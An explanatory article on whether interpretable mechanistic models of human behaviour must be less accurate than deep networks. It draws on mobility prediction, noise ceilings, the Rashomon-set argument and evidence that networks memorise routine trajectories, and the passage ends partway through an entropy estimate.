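# Interpretability and predictive accuracy: deep networks and mechanistic models of human behaviour

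## What are the two kinds of model, and how are their predictions scored?

Behavioural prediction means forecasting what people will do next from a record of what they, or people like them, did before. Transport planners and epidemiologists want to know where people will travel. Psychologists want to know which of two gambles a volunteer will take, and what the choice reveals about how people decide. Researchers make these forecasts with two kinds of model. A deep network has many layers of learned weights, and its builders don't assign the weights a behavioural meaning in advance. A mechanistic model starts from a few stated processes that its builders assume produce the behaviour, and its parameters have a behavioural meaning.

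A mechanistic model is interpretable because a person can follow its stated processes from input to prediction. A deep network is usually opaque, even to someone who can inspect every weight. (The term "mechanistic interpretability" refers to the study of a trained network's internals, not to mechanistic models.) Many researchers believe that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Testing that belief requires defining accuracy carefully, and human movement is a convenient first subject because the task is easy to state.

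### A week of stops

In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) followed 454 students of the Technical University of Denmark for between three months and a year. Each student's phone recorded its location every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a stay of more than 15 minutes in one spot as a stop, and grouped neighbouring stops into places about the size of a large building. Their chart of one student's weeks shows mornings in class and evenings at home, but also short stops, new places, considerable day-to-day variation and a change of home in week 20.

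Next-location prediction means forecasting the next place a person will visit from the places visited so far. A simplified, invented week can show how each kind of model does this. A student goes from home to the lecture hall and straight back on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday. On Tuesday the student stops at the gym on the way home, and on Friday at a café. On Saturday the student goes only to the gym and back, and on Sunday stays in. That makes fifteen stops: seven at home, five at the lecture hall, two at the gym and one at the café. Now it is Monday again, and the student is about to leave the lecture hall.

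### How a recurrent network learns the next stop

Most deep networks for this task contain a recurrent neural network, which processes the stops in order. It turns each place into a list of numbers by means of a lookup table, whose entries training will adjust. At stop *i* it combines the numbers for the current place, *x*ᵢ, with a running summary of the earlier stops, *h*ᵢ₋₁, which researchers call the hidden state:

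*h*ᵢ = tanh(*W x*ᵢ + *U h*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*)

The weights *W*, *U* and *b* are the same at every stop, and the tanh function keeps each result between −1 and 1. After the last stop, a final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every place on the map. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

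Before training, the network's weights are random, so its probabilities are worthless. Training runs the network on thousands of recorded sequences and adjusts every weight slightly to raise the probability of the place the person actually went next. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent network this way, minimising the average of −log(probability of the true next place). Given enough weeks of data, and the day of the week among its inputs, a network could learn to favour the gym after a Tuesday lecture without anyone specifying that Tuesdays matter. The trained network may have no single weight that represents Tuesday.

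A plain recurrent network tends to lose information from early in a long sequence. Some later designs add gates that control how much of the old summary survives each step. Others use attention mechanisms, which score past information by its relevance, so last Tuesday's gym visit can count for more than yesterday's trip home (Luca, Barlacchi and colleagues, *A Survey on Deep Learning for Human Mobility*, 2020). Newer systems use transformers and graph networks. According to *Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agent* (2026), these also offer little transparency about individual decisions.

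### How a mechanistic model predicts it

Song, Koren and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility*, proposed what researchers now call the exploration and preferential return model. It assumes that a person about to move either goes somewhere new or returns to a known place. The probability of going somewhere new is

P(new) = ρ × S^(−γ)

where S is the number of different places the person has visited so far. The parameter ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets the person's general inclination to explore. The parameter γ (gamma), zero or greater, sets how quickly that inclination fades as the list of known places grows; at γ = 0 it would never fade. With the remaining probability, 1 − P(new), the person returns, and picks among known places in proportion to past visits. For a trip to a new place, the model draws a distance from a distribution with many short jumps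 and a few very long ones, and a direction at random.

Song and colleagues measured γ at 0.21 and an average ρ of about 0.6, using two weeks of hourly locations from 1,000 users of a location-based service. The invented student knows four places, so P(new) = 0.6 × 4^(−0.21), or about 0.45. After 200 places it would be 0.20. That is close to the rate for the students in Copenhagen, who visited about 200 places in a year. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of the students' moves went to new places.

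The other 55% is the probability that the student returns to a place already visited. Excluding the lecture hall, where the student already is, there are ten past visits: seven to home, two to the gym and one to the café. The model therefore gives home a probability of 0.39, the gym 0.11 and the café 0.06.

This forecast ignores the day and where the student is setting out from. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not reproduce the short-term order of visits, but they built it for long-run patterns, which it predicts well. If each move reaches a new place with probability proportional to S^(−γ), then the number of places, S, grows with the number of moves *n* as *n*^(1/(1+γ)). Long stays slow the moves down, so *n* grows with time as *t*^0.8. Together these imply that S grows as about *t*^0.67. The phone records gave an exponent of 0.6, which agrees within the margin of error.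 The model also implies that visits to a person's *k*-th favourite place fall off as *k*^(−1.21), and the measured exponent was −1.2.

Psychologists build mechanistic models in the same way. In reward learning the error-correction rule, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, present under its usual name of Rescorla-Wagner, takes one line:

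new value = old value + α × (reward − old value), for example 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Here a person valued a slot machine at 0.5 and then won 1. With a learning rate α of 0.2, the value moved a fifth of the way towards the reward, to 0.6. Wilson and Collins again use the softmax function to turn values into choice probabilities, with a parameter β for how consistently the person picks the better option. If two machines are worth 0.6 and 0.2 and β = 3, the person has a 77% chance of choosing the better one.

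### Markov models

The Markov model, a table of transition frequencies, falls between the two kinds of model. The student left the lecture hall five times last week, three times for home and once each for the gym and the café, so the row for the lecture hall is 60% home, 20% gym and 20% café. A reader can check every entry against the diary, so the table is as interpretable as a model can be. But it doesn't describe a process such as exploring or forming a habit, and it gives a place missing from the record a probability of zero. If the current place is itself new, the table has no row for it, and Cuttone and colleagues fall back on the person's most frequent place. In *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets*, Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022) use Markov models as a baseline because they only summarise their training data.

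Usage varies. *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation* (Pang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts Markov and mechanistic models in one family because both have an explicit structure that an analyst can inspect, and it calls count-based sequence models a bridge to neural ones. This grouping is reasonable for questions of readability, but it hides a difference that matters for prediction elsewhere. Unlike a transition table, which records where somebody went, the mechanistic parameters ρ and γ are claims about how people behave.

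A longer memory would let the table capture more of the routine, but the number of entries grows quickly. With 200 places, a table that conditions on the current place has 40,000 entries, and one that also conditions on the previous place has 8 million. The Copenhagen students made just under three stops a day, or about a thousand moves each per year, so nearly every entry in the larger table would be empty. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it uses the same weights for every sequence, which is a large part of its appeal.

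### Scoring a prediction

Any flexible model can score well on the data used to set its parameters, so researchers fit models on training data and score them on held-back test data. In *Mixing individual and collective behaviors to predict out-of-routine mobility*, Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2025) train on the earliest 80% of each person's daily trajectories and test on the latest 20%, so a person with fifty recorded days has forty for training and ten for testing. Some teams also set aside validation data for choosing a model's settings.

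Next-location predictions are usually scored by ACC@5, the share of cases in which the model's five most likely places include the true next one. If the five include the true place at seven of ten test stops, ACC@5 is 70%. The measure is lenient because it allows five guesses. The invented student has only four known places, so any model that lists them all is right at every stop except those at new places. ACC@5 also ignores confidence, since the true place counts the same whether it is ranked first or fifth.

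Negative log-likelihood does reflect the model's confidence. It is the average, over the test cases, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did. A lower score is better. The two readable models compare as follows for the student leaving the lecture hall.

| What the student does | Markov: probability | Markov: score | Exploration and return: probability | Exploration and return: score |
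|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Goes to the gym | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| Goes to the café | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.06 | 2.90 |
| Goes somewhere new | 0 | infinite | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The Markov model scores better while the student visits only known places, but a single new place ruins its average. (In practice, modellers reserve a little probability for unseen places.) The 0.45 in the last row covers all new places together, which is easier than predicting the specific place, and it would earn the model no credit under ACC@5.

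Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on data from 160 psychological experiments. For volunteers outside the training data, Centaur's negative log-likelihood averaged 0.44, against 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. Converted back to probabilities, these scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the response the volunteer gave, while the specialised models assigned 57%.

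Even a perfect model would make some errors. Suppose the student chooses at random on leaving the lecture hall, with the odds in the Markov table. Then no model can, on average, name the next stop correctly more than 60% of the time or achieve a negative log-likelihood below 0.95. This limit is the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given the randomness in the behaviour. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* gives a laboratory example. Seven models of how people recognise emotions in faces averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People often gave different labels to the same facial movements, which put the ceiling at 0.88, so the models were 0.20 below the best attainable score, rather than the 0.32 that separated them from a perfect one. This ceiling applies only to models that use facial movements alone; a model that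 also used information about the person judging might exceed it.

Nobody can run a student's Monday twice, so for movement the ceiling is harder to find. Xu and colleagues define it as one minus the lowest error that any predictor could reach from the given information, and stress that real data never show it directly. The usual method, which *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes, goes through entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable a sequence is. Researchers estimate the entropy S (not the S of the exploration formula) and solve for Π, the highest attainable share of correct guesses:

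S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of candidate places, and H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Π. For the student, who has three destinations and an entropy of 1.37 bits, the answer is 0.6, as expected.

On mobile phone records, this method once produced a ceiling of 93%, which researchers still quote. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) attributes that figure largely to people staying where they are, and arrives at about 71% for movement. Cuttone and colleagues found the same effect in the students. When the task was to predict which 50-metre grid cell a student would occupy 15 minutes later, the ceiling was about 0.95 and a Markov model scored about 0.7, but the rule "same cell as before" did almost exactly as well as the model. When the task was to predict the next place, the ceiling fell to about 0.68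 and the Markov score to about 0.4. Accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same task.

### New data or a new setting

Many published scores come from tests on new data from the same source, either later days from the same people or further volunteers in the same experiment. A test in a new setting changes something that stayed fixed during training, such as the city or the kind of choice on offer. A model's transfer is how well it predicts in a setting other than the one it was fitted in. Binz and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They held back 10% of the volunteers in each experiment for the first kind. For the second, they used experiments that Centaur had not trained on, including a familiar learning task with magic carpets in place of spaceships and a study of logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately kept out of the training data.

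The two tests could rank models differently. A transition table of Copenhagen buildings has no entries for Aarhus, and neither does a recurrent network's lookup table of places, unless someone redesigns the network's inputs. The exploration and preferential return model doesn't depend on particular places, so it can at least make a prediction in Aarhus, though we would have to measure whether people there share the same ρ and γ. The difficulty of tests on the same source also varies with trajectory overlap, which is the share of a test trajectory that already appears, in order, in some training trajectory.

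### The dispute

The argument for deep networks is that movement has many causes and simple models leave most of them out. In their survey, Luca and colleagues find that older methods work well on small amounts of data but need much hand-crafting and miss long-term dependencies. A network can use weather, public events and personal preferences as well as the places people visit. On this view, networks are harder to interpret but capture more of what makes people move. Bontorin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which Markov models are easier to interpret but often predict less accurately.

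Mechanistic models are less flexible than deep networks, but Pang and colleagues list transparency, data efficiency and control as strengths of models with explicit rules. They concede that such models are usually not enough on their own to simulate a varied population realistically.

Pappalardo, Manley and colleagues (2023) write in *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* that deep networks capture many dimensions of mobility, but that the reasoning behind a prediction is hard to reconstruct, and that the networks depend so heavily on their training data that they may not work in other regions. They describe mechanistic models, whether of individual trips or, like the gravity model, of flows between places, as interpretable by design and transferring well, but say that their simple mechanisms capture only a few dimensions. The article is a perspective and does not measure these differences.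 The accuracy claimed for networks and the transfer claimed for mechanistic models are also measured by different tests, so both claims could be true.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose hybrid models that combine explicit behavioural mechanisms with flexible learned parts, and judge that the potential of such combinations is "yet to be fully explored". A hybrid might, for instance, keep the mechanism for choosing between exploring and returning, but use a network to choose the destination.

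## What is lost when a model of behaviour cannot be read?

Suppose a city plans a metro station beside the lecture hall, and a planner has a model that predicts where the invented student goes next. The planner might want to trace a single prediction from input to output, to see why the model gives home a probability of 60% and to catch any mistake. The planner might also want to read a parameter as a fact about people, as psychologists do with a learning rate, or to predict the effect of a change that nobody has observed, such as the opening of the station. People call a model interpretable if it allows any of these, although the definition used so far covers only the first.

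*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints a complete model of whether someone released from jail will be arrested again within two years. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. It therefore predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, and anyone can check this in seconds.

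The cut-off at 23, however, is not a fact about how people age. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A different sample or λ could move the cut-off or remove the rule. The list is no better at answering what-if questions. If a court sealed one of the 22-year-old's two offences, the prediction would change to no arrest, though the person would be the same. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them, so a model can be interpretable but have no causal meaning.

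The exploration and preferential return model has parameters that are claims about people, but it contains no stations or travel times, so it can't help with the metro. A deep network could take the station as an input. Pappalardo and colleagues imagine a similar use, in which an AI model predicts how travel to an area would change if the authorities restricted access to a university there. The network would produce a number, but its accuracy would depend on whether the network had learned what draws people to the area or only what tends to accompany their visits. That is hard to check in a model nobody can read.

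### Explanations added afterwards

A common remedy for opacity is to build a second, simpler model that approximates the network's predictions. Rudin objects that this model cannot be a completely faithful explanation of the network, because if it were, the network would be unnecessary. If it agrees with the network in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

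Even an explanation that reproduces a model's predictions may compute them differently. US courts use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that it may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself.

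COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules above are about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a strong argument against COMPAS but a weaker one against deep networks. COMPAS is unreadable because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin expects it would be interpretable if the company published it.

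Explanations of deep networks leave out much of how the network reached its answer. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the answer, but Rudin shows that the maps of one dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same. Similarly, in mobility research, a planner who learns from a list of influential inputs that weather and time of day mattered still doesn't know how the network combined them. Pappalardo and colleagues add that explanation methods borrowed from tabular and image data have been criticised for misrepresenting how much each input matters.

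*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfect explanation would describe just one of many networks that training could have produced. Another training run might yield an equally accurate network with different internals. In earlier work that the paper cites, models of almost identical accuracy gave contradictory explanations, in which the same input raised the prediction in one model and lowered it in another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats such disagreement as a reason to question how trustworthy explanations are. Psychologists who hope to extract a theory from a trained network, which a later section discusses, would therefore need to check whether a second network yields the same theory.

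Some researchers now train networks to be readable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* fixes a set of concepts and how the network's output is attributed to them, so separate training runs can be described with the same concepts even though their weights differ. *XNNTab* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to networks for tabular data. This auxiliary network re-expresses their internal activity as features, only a few of which are active at a time. As of December 2026, tools of this kind can identify features that matter to a prediction but do not fully explain how a large network computes it.

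### The case for accepting opacity

The best-known defence of unreadable models is a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman on the "two cultures" of statistics. Researchers in one culture assume a process that generated the data and estimate its parameters, while those in the other leave the process unknown and look for whichever algorithm predicts new cases best. Breiman complained that researchers in the first culture seldom checked how well their models fitted. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data and draw different conclusions about nature, even though both models passed the standard tests. He called this abundance of equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give incompatible accounts of the same crimes.

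Different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats a model's parameters as facts about people. Song and colleagues' model reproduces the rate at which people accumulate new places, but a different mechanism might reproduce it too. Pappalardo and colleagues note that simple decision mechanisms can generate the observed patterns of movement, but concede that in many cases nobody has shown that people actually decide this way.

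Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argued that psychology's focus on explaining behaviour had produced intricate theories with little or unknown power to predict it, and that more attention to prediction would eventually improve understanding too. *Putting Psychology to the Test* notes that when engineers miscalculate, bridges fall down, but a psychologist can misinterpret *p*-values for a whole career without any result exposing the mistake. This is a good reason to test theories' predictions on new data, but it doesn't favour opaque models, because mechanistic models can be tested in the same way.

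In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan defends opaque models more directly, starting from a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling placed two types of coin on a chequerboard to represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The moves continue until no coin has to move, and the board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own type.

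We can learn from Schelling's model of segregation without following each coin, whether it runs on a board or a computer. At first, though, there was no evidence that the preferences it assumes move real households. Until researchers looked for that evidence, the model showed only how segregation could arise. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding. A network that predicts schizophrenia from medical records could therefore help us understand the illness if other research connected what the network relies on to the illness itself.

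The comparison with Schelling's board supports the argument less than it seems to. Researchers knew what to look for in real cities because the board has one stated mechanism, a preference about neighbours, whereas a network has none. Sullivan has since written that the high-level features a model relies on matter more than its inner details, which implies that someone has to identify those features. Opacity is therefore distinct from link uncertainty but makes it harder to reduce. Philosophers are still debating the comparison. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without stating what produces it.

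### Why the trade-off is not a theorem

Breiman also believed that accuracy generally requires complexity. A version of this can be proved for training data. If a flexible class of models contains every model in a simpler class, its best member fits the training data at least as well as the simpler class's best member. There is no such guarantee for new data.

Last week's transition table for the invented student gave home 60%, and the gym and the café 20% each. A more flexible table could have a separate row for each weekday, with home for Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, the gym for Tuesday and the café for Friday. It would fit last week perfectly, whereas always guessing home fits only three days in five. But if the student really chooses at random, with the odds in the first table, always guessing home will be right 60% of the time on average next week. The weekday table will be right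 60% of the time on three days and 20% of the time on the other two, an average of 44%. If the student does have a fixed weekly routine, the weekday table will predict much better, and we can tell which is true only from new data.

The Rashomon effect gives a reason to expect simple models to do well. Breiman used it against models with readable parameters, but Rudin turns it round: if many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the argument precise. They define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in a class whose average training loss is within a tolerance θ of the lowest loss in that class:

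loss(*f*) ≤ lowest loss + θ

If the best model has a loss of 0.300 and θ is 0.010, then every model with a loss of up to 0.310 belongs to the set. Semenova and colleagues prove that the set contains simple models when

- the loss is smooth, so that two models that differ by a distance δ have losses that differ by at most *K* × δ, for some constant *K*;
- every good complex model has a simple model within the distance δ;
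- the set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, and not just isolated points.

With *K* = 1 and δ = 0.005, the simple model nearest to the best complex one has a loss of at most 0.305, so it belongs to the set. A larger set can contain more separate neighbourhoods, each with its own simple model. Because the simple class is smaller, its members' training losses also better predict their losses on new data.

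The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition also depends on what counts as simple. For example, Semenova and colleagues list the result that a model restricted to *N* different output values can come within 1/(2*N*) of any model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Coming within 0.005 takes 100 values, and a planner would not find a model with 100 separate cases simple, though a mathematician would. The researchers say that most of the conditions are hard to verify on real data. They suggest checking instead whether several very different algorithms score about the same. If they do, the set is probably large, and a readable model is worth searching for.

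In the 2025 paper, Rudin connects the size of the set of about equally good models to noise. When outcomes are partly random, flexible models do worse on new data, so modellers switch to simpler classes, in which a larger share of models are about equally good. The argument may fail when outcomes are certain, as in image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always contains a chair and huge networks dominate.

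The evidence from noisy problems mostly favours readable models. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and readability because the simple models of the time were either linear or unoptimised trees. In Rudin's own work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more than changing the algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data.

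Other comparisons show that the results depend heavily on the choice of readable model. *XNNTab* reports F1 scores on seven tabular datasets. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Readable model | Smallest shortfall from the best opaque model | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.015 | 0.616 |
| Decision tree | 0.016 | 0.190 |
| XNNTab | none (0.001 ahead) | 0.064 |

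A readable model need not be much less accurate. Logistic regression falls well short of the best opaque model, but XNNTab, which is also readable, is within 0.02 of it on six of the seven datasets. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those that search explicitly for a sparse model take significantly longer to train.

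Human behaviour is noisy, so the Rashomon argument ought to apply to it. But most of the evidence for that argument comes from tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, which are unlike a year of someone's movements or the text of a psychological experiment. In the comparison by Binz and colleagues, Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models by too wide a margin to call a tie. There may be no readable model that comes closer, or there may be one that nobody has found yet. We can't use the theorem to decide between these possibilities, because its conditions may not hold for this kind of data.

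The argument also supports only some of what the planner wants. A simple model from the Rashomon set lets the planner trace how a prediction is made. It doesn't show that the parameters are true of people, since another simple model in the set may imply a different mechanism. Models that predict last year's data equally well may also make completely different predictions about the new station.

### Short models and readable models

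Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to how readable it is.

*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) asks how few rules can account for a person's choices between gambles. Seror derives eight rules without adjustable parameters from theories of choice. The salience rule, for instance, uses the payoffs with the greatest contrast, and another rule compares only the most likely payoffs. Seror assigns each choice to a rule that would have produced it, relying on as few rules as possible overall. The resulting index is near 1 if a single rule can account for almost all of the person's choices.

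For 686 volunteers who each made at least 400 choices, the index averaged 0.545. But two of the rules, "take the left option" and "take the right option", together cover every possible choice and produce an average index of about 0.52 by themselves. The index exceeded this floor by an average of 0.028, and by 0.015 and 0.006 in two other datasets. Salience alone recovered about 40% of the excess in the main dataset, and three rules (salience, the most likely payoff and regret) recovered 82%.

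Some of this structure appears to be real. For 61.5% of the volunteers, the index was significantly higher than cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, would generate when fitted to the same person. That share fell to 23% when Seror also allowed for chance differences in the gambles each person saw. The index also describes choices only after they are made. Three rules could account for most of the excess, but a short list of rules is not yet a predictive model, because it doesn't specify which rule someone will use next.

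A short formula also does not guarantee that people can anticipate what a model will do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts from social media, ordered by one of 25 ranking algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers expected them to succeed only when the algorithm followed a single concept that comes readily to mind, and when people and the algorithm applied that concept in the same way.

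People correctly predicted the algorithms that met all of these criteria 85% of the time and the others 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The complexity of the computation mattered little. Participants did well on a ranking by writing quality, which was judged by a large language model with an enormous number of weights. They did badly on a count of first-person pronouns, which takes one line of code, because they didn't think to look for pronouns. Anyone told about the pronouns could have predicted that ranking perfectly, so the experiment measures how easily people discover a pattern from examples rather than how readable a published formula is.

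It also shows that people can predict an algorithm without understanding it. When the algorithm ranked posts only by likes, many participants believed that retweets, replies and views counted too, but they could still answer correctly because popular posts tend to score highly on all of them. Their mistake would start to matter if posts with many likes no longer tended to have many retweets. A planner who has learned to predict a mobility network's output on ordinary weekdays could be wrong for the same reason when the new station opens.

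## Do deep networks memorise people's routines?

A network can score well on ordinary weekdays without learning anything that would still apply after a new station opens. If most test trips repeat trips in the training data, recalling them is enough. Other fields had already met this problem. In popular question-answering datasets, 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training data. Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues looked for the same thing in next-location prediction in 2022, and concluded that the networks memorise trajectories instead of generalising. (A later section asks whether Centaur relies on shortcuts.)

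They used five public datasets. Three consist of check-ins, which are posts announcing where the user is. One of these comes from the social network Gowalla and two come from Foursquare, for New York and Tokyo. The other two datasets record the positions of taxis in Porto and San Francisco every 10 to 15 seconds. The taxi data contain little information about anyone's routine, since passengers usually decide where a taxi goes.

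The researchers trained on the earliest 70% of each user's trajectories, used the next 10% for validation and tested on the latest 20%. They compared a first-order Markov chain, which is a transition table like the student's, with five networks, the simplest of which is a plain recurrent network. ST-RNN adds information about time and distance, while DeepMove and LSTPM process a person's long-term history separately from the current trajectory. STAN, which uses attention to relate times and places, was the most accurate overall on every dataset.

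### Working out an overlap score

For each test trajectory *R*, Luca and colleagues searched all the training trajectories, including other people's, for the trajectory *P* that resembled it most. They measured resemblance in three ways:

- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of places that *P* and *R* share, divided by the number of places that appear in either. It ignores order.
- **Longest common subtrajectory** is the longest series of stops that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of *R*. This is the trajectory overlap defined earlier.
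- **Overlap from the end** counts matching stops backwards from the last one until the first mismatch, and divides by the length of *R*.

Jaccard similarity is |*P* ∩ *R*| / |*P* ∪ *R*|. The paper instead gives (|*P* ∪ *R*| − |*P* ∩ *R*|) / |*P* ∪ *R*|, which is the Jaccard distance and equals 0 when the two sets of places are identical. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes a score of 1 as full overlap and the models' accuracy rises with the score.

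In this example, the invented student's first week is the training data, and each day is one trajectory. On a later test day, the student goes from home to the café, the gym and then the lecture hall, where the record ends. On the first Tuesday, the student went from home to the lecture hall, the gym and then back home. The two days share three of four different places, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/4, or 0.75. (The printed formula would give 0.25.) At most two of the test day's four stops appear in the same order on Tuesday, such as home and then the gym, so the common subtrajectory score is 0.50. The test day ends at the lecture hall and Tuesday ended at home, so the overlap from the end is 0.

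No other day of the first week scores higher on any measure, so the same day is mostly familiar, half familiar or entirely new, depending on the measure.

### Accuracy at each level of overlap

Depending on the dataset, 43% to 72% of test trajectories shared at least half their points with a training trajectory. Luca and colleagues sorted the test trajectories into five bins by overlap and calculated ACC@5 for each bin. These are the results for two of the datasets, with overlap measured by the longest common subtrajectory.

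| Dataset and model | 0–20% overlap | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Markov chain | 10.2% | 33.6% | 65.3% | 85.8% | 98.7% |
| New York, plain recurrent network | 13.2% | 27.1% | 50.4% | 52.8% | 86.9% |
| New York, STAN | 18.6% | 33.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% | 92.5% |
| Porto taxis, Markov chain | 27.4% | 30.2% | 34.3% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| Porto taxis, plain recurrent network | 29.3% | 38.1% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 64.9% |
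| Porto taxis, STAN | 32.9% | 42.3% | 49.2% | 55.8% | 67.9% |

Every model does much better on familiar trajectories, so a single average over the whole test set is a poor measure of how well a model does on new ones. Luca and colleagues recommend reporting results for each bin separately, which would be an improvement whatever causes the difference.

Their summary overstates the results. They describe accuracy as 5% or less on unseen trajectories and 90% or more on those with high overlap. They tested five networks on five datasets with three measures, which gives 75 scores in each overlap bin. In the lowest bin, only 11 of the 75 scores are at or below 5%, and the best is 41%. In the highest bin, 14 of the 75 reach 90%.

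They also report that the networks do worse than the Markov chain on unfamiliar trajectories. In the lowest bin, the plain recurrent network loses 8 of its 15 comparisons, including all three on Gowalla. STAN loses only two, on Porto by Jaccard similarity and on Tokyo by overlap from the end. Across all five networks, the Markov chain wins 21 of the 75 comparisons. A better conclusion would be that a weak network can do worse than a Markov chain on unfamiliar trips, but a strong one usually does better, though often by only a few percentage points.

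### Are unfamiliar trips simply harder?

Low accuracy on trips that overlap little with the training data doesn't prove that a network has memorised anything. A student who goes home after most lectures will probably do so next month, and a model that predicts this is using a pattern that holds beyond the training data. Like a model that had memorised its training data, it would do well on familiar trips and badly on unfamiliar ones.

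The Markov chain produces the same rising curve, although it stores its training data only one step at a time. A network that had memorised whole trajectories should therefore pull further ahead of the chain as overlap grows. STAN's lead is larger in the highest bin than in the lowest in 8 of the 15 comparisons, which is about what chance would give. On Gowalla and Porto the lead grows by every measure, but on both Foursquare datasets it shrinks or the chain moves further ahead. Memorisation of long sequences might explain the Porto results, but it can't explain the New York ones.

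Unfamiliar trips are also harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the model, since many of them lead to places the person has never visited. Cuttone and colleagues found that the Copenhagen students went only once to about 70% of the places they visited. The researchers also tried to predict whether the next stop would be somewhere new, using the current place, the time and phone activity. Their best model identified 65% of the visits to new places, but only 30% of the visits it flagged as new really were. Predicting which new place someone will visit must be harder still.

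*On estimating the predictability of human mobility* (Teixeira, Almeida and Viana, 2021) separates movement into routine and novelty for this reason, and argues that the history of visited places is a poor predictor of novelty. Unfamiliar trips may also come disproportionately from people with irregular lives, so the lowest bin may contain different people as well as different trips.

Smolak, Rohm and Sila-Nowicka (2022), in *Explaining human mobility predictions through a pattern matching algorithm*, provide evidence that the effect comes largely from the data. They took about a month of movements from 500 phones in London and predicted each person's sequence with recurrent networks, random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) and Markov chains. They also measured how similar each person's training and test sequences were. Similarity explained up to 90% of the variation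 in accuracy between sequences for predicting where someone would be in the next time interval, and 61% for predicting the next place. These figures are for the random forests, which were the most accurate type of model and slightly better than the networks. Accuracy therefore depends on repetition even for methods that are not deep networks.

### How predictable is movement?

To tell whether a network is failing on unfamiliar trips, we would need to know the noise ceiling for those trips. The best-known ceiling for movement, 93%, comes from a 2010 study of 45,000 phone users. Each call placed the user in the cell around a phone mast, an area of about 3 square kilometres, and the researchers calculated how predictable the user's cell was from hour to hour.

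They estimated entropy with a method borrowed from data compression. For each position *i* in a sequence of length *n*, it finds the length Λᵢ of the shortest series of places starting there that has not occurred earlier. The estimate is

S = log₂(*n*) / (average of Λᵢ)

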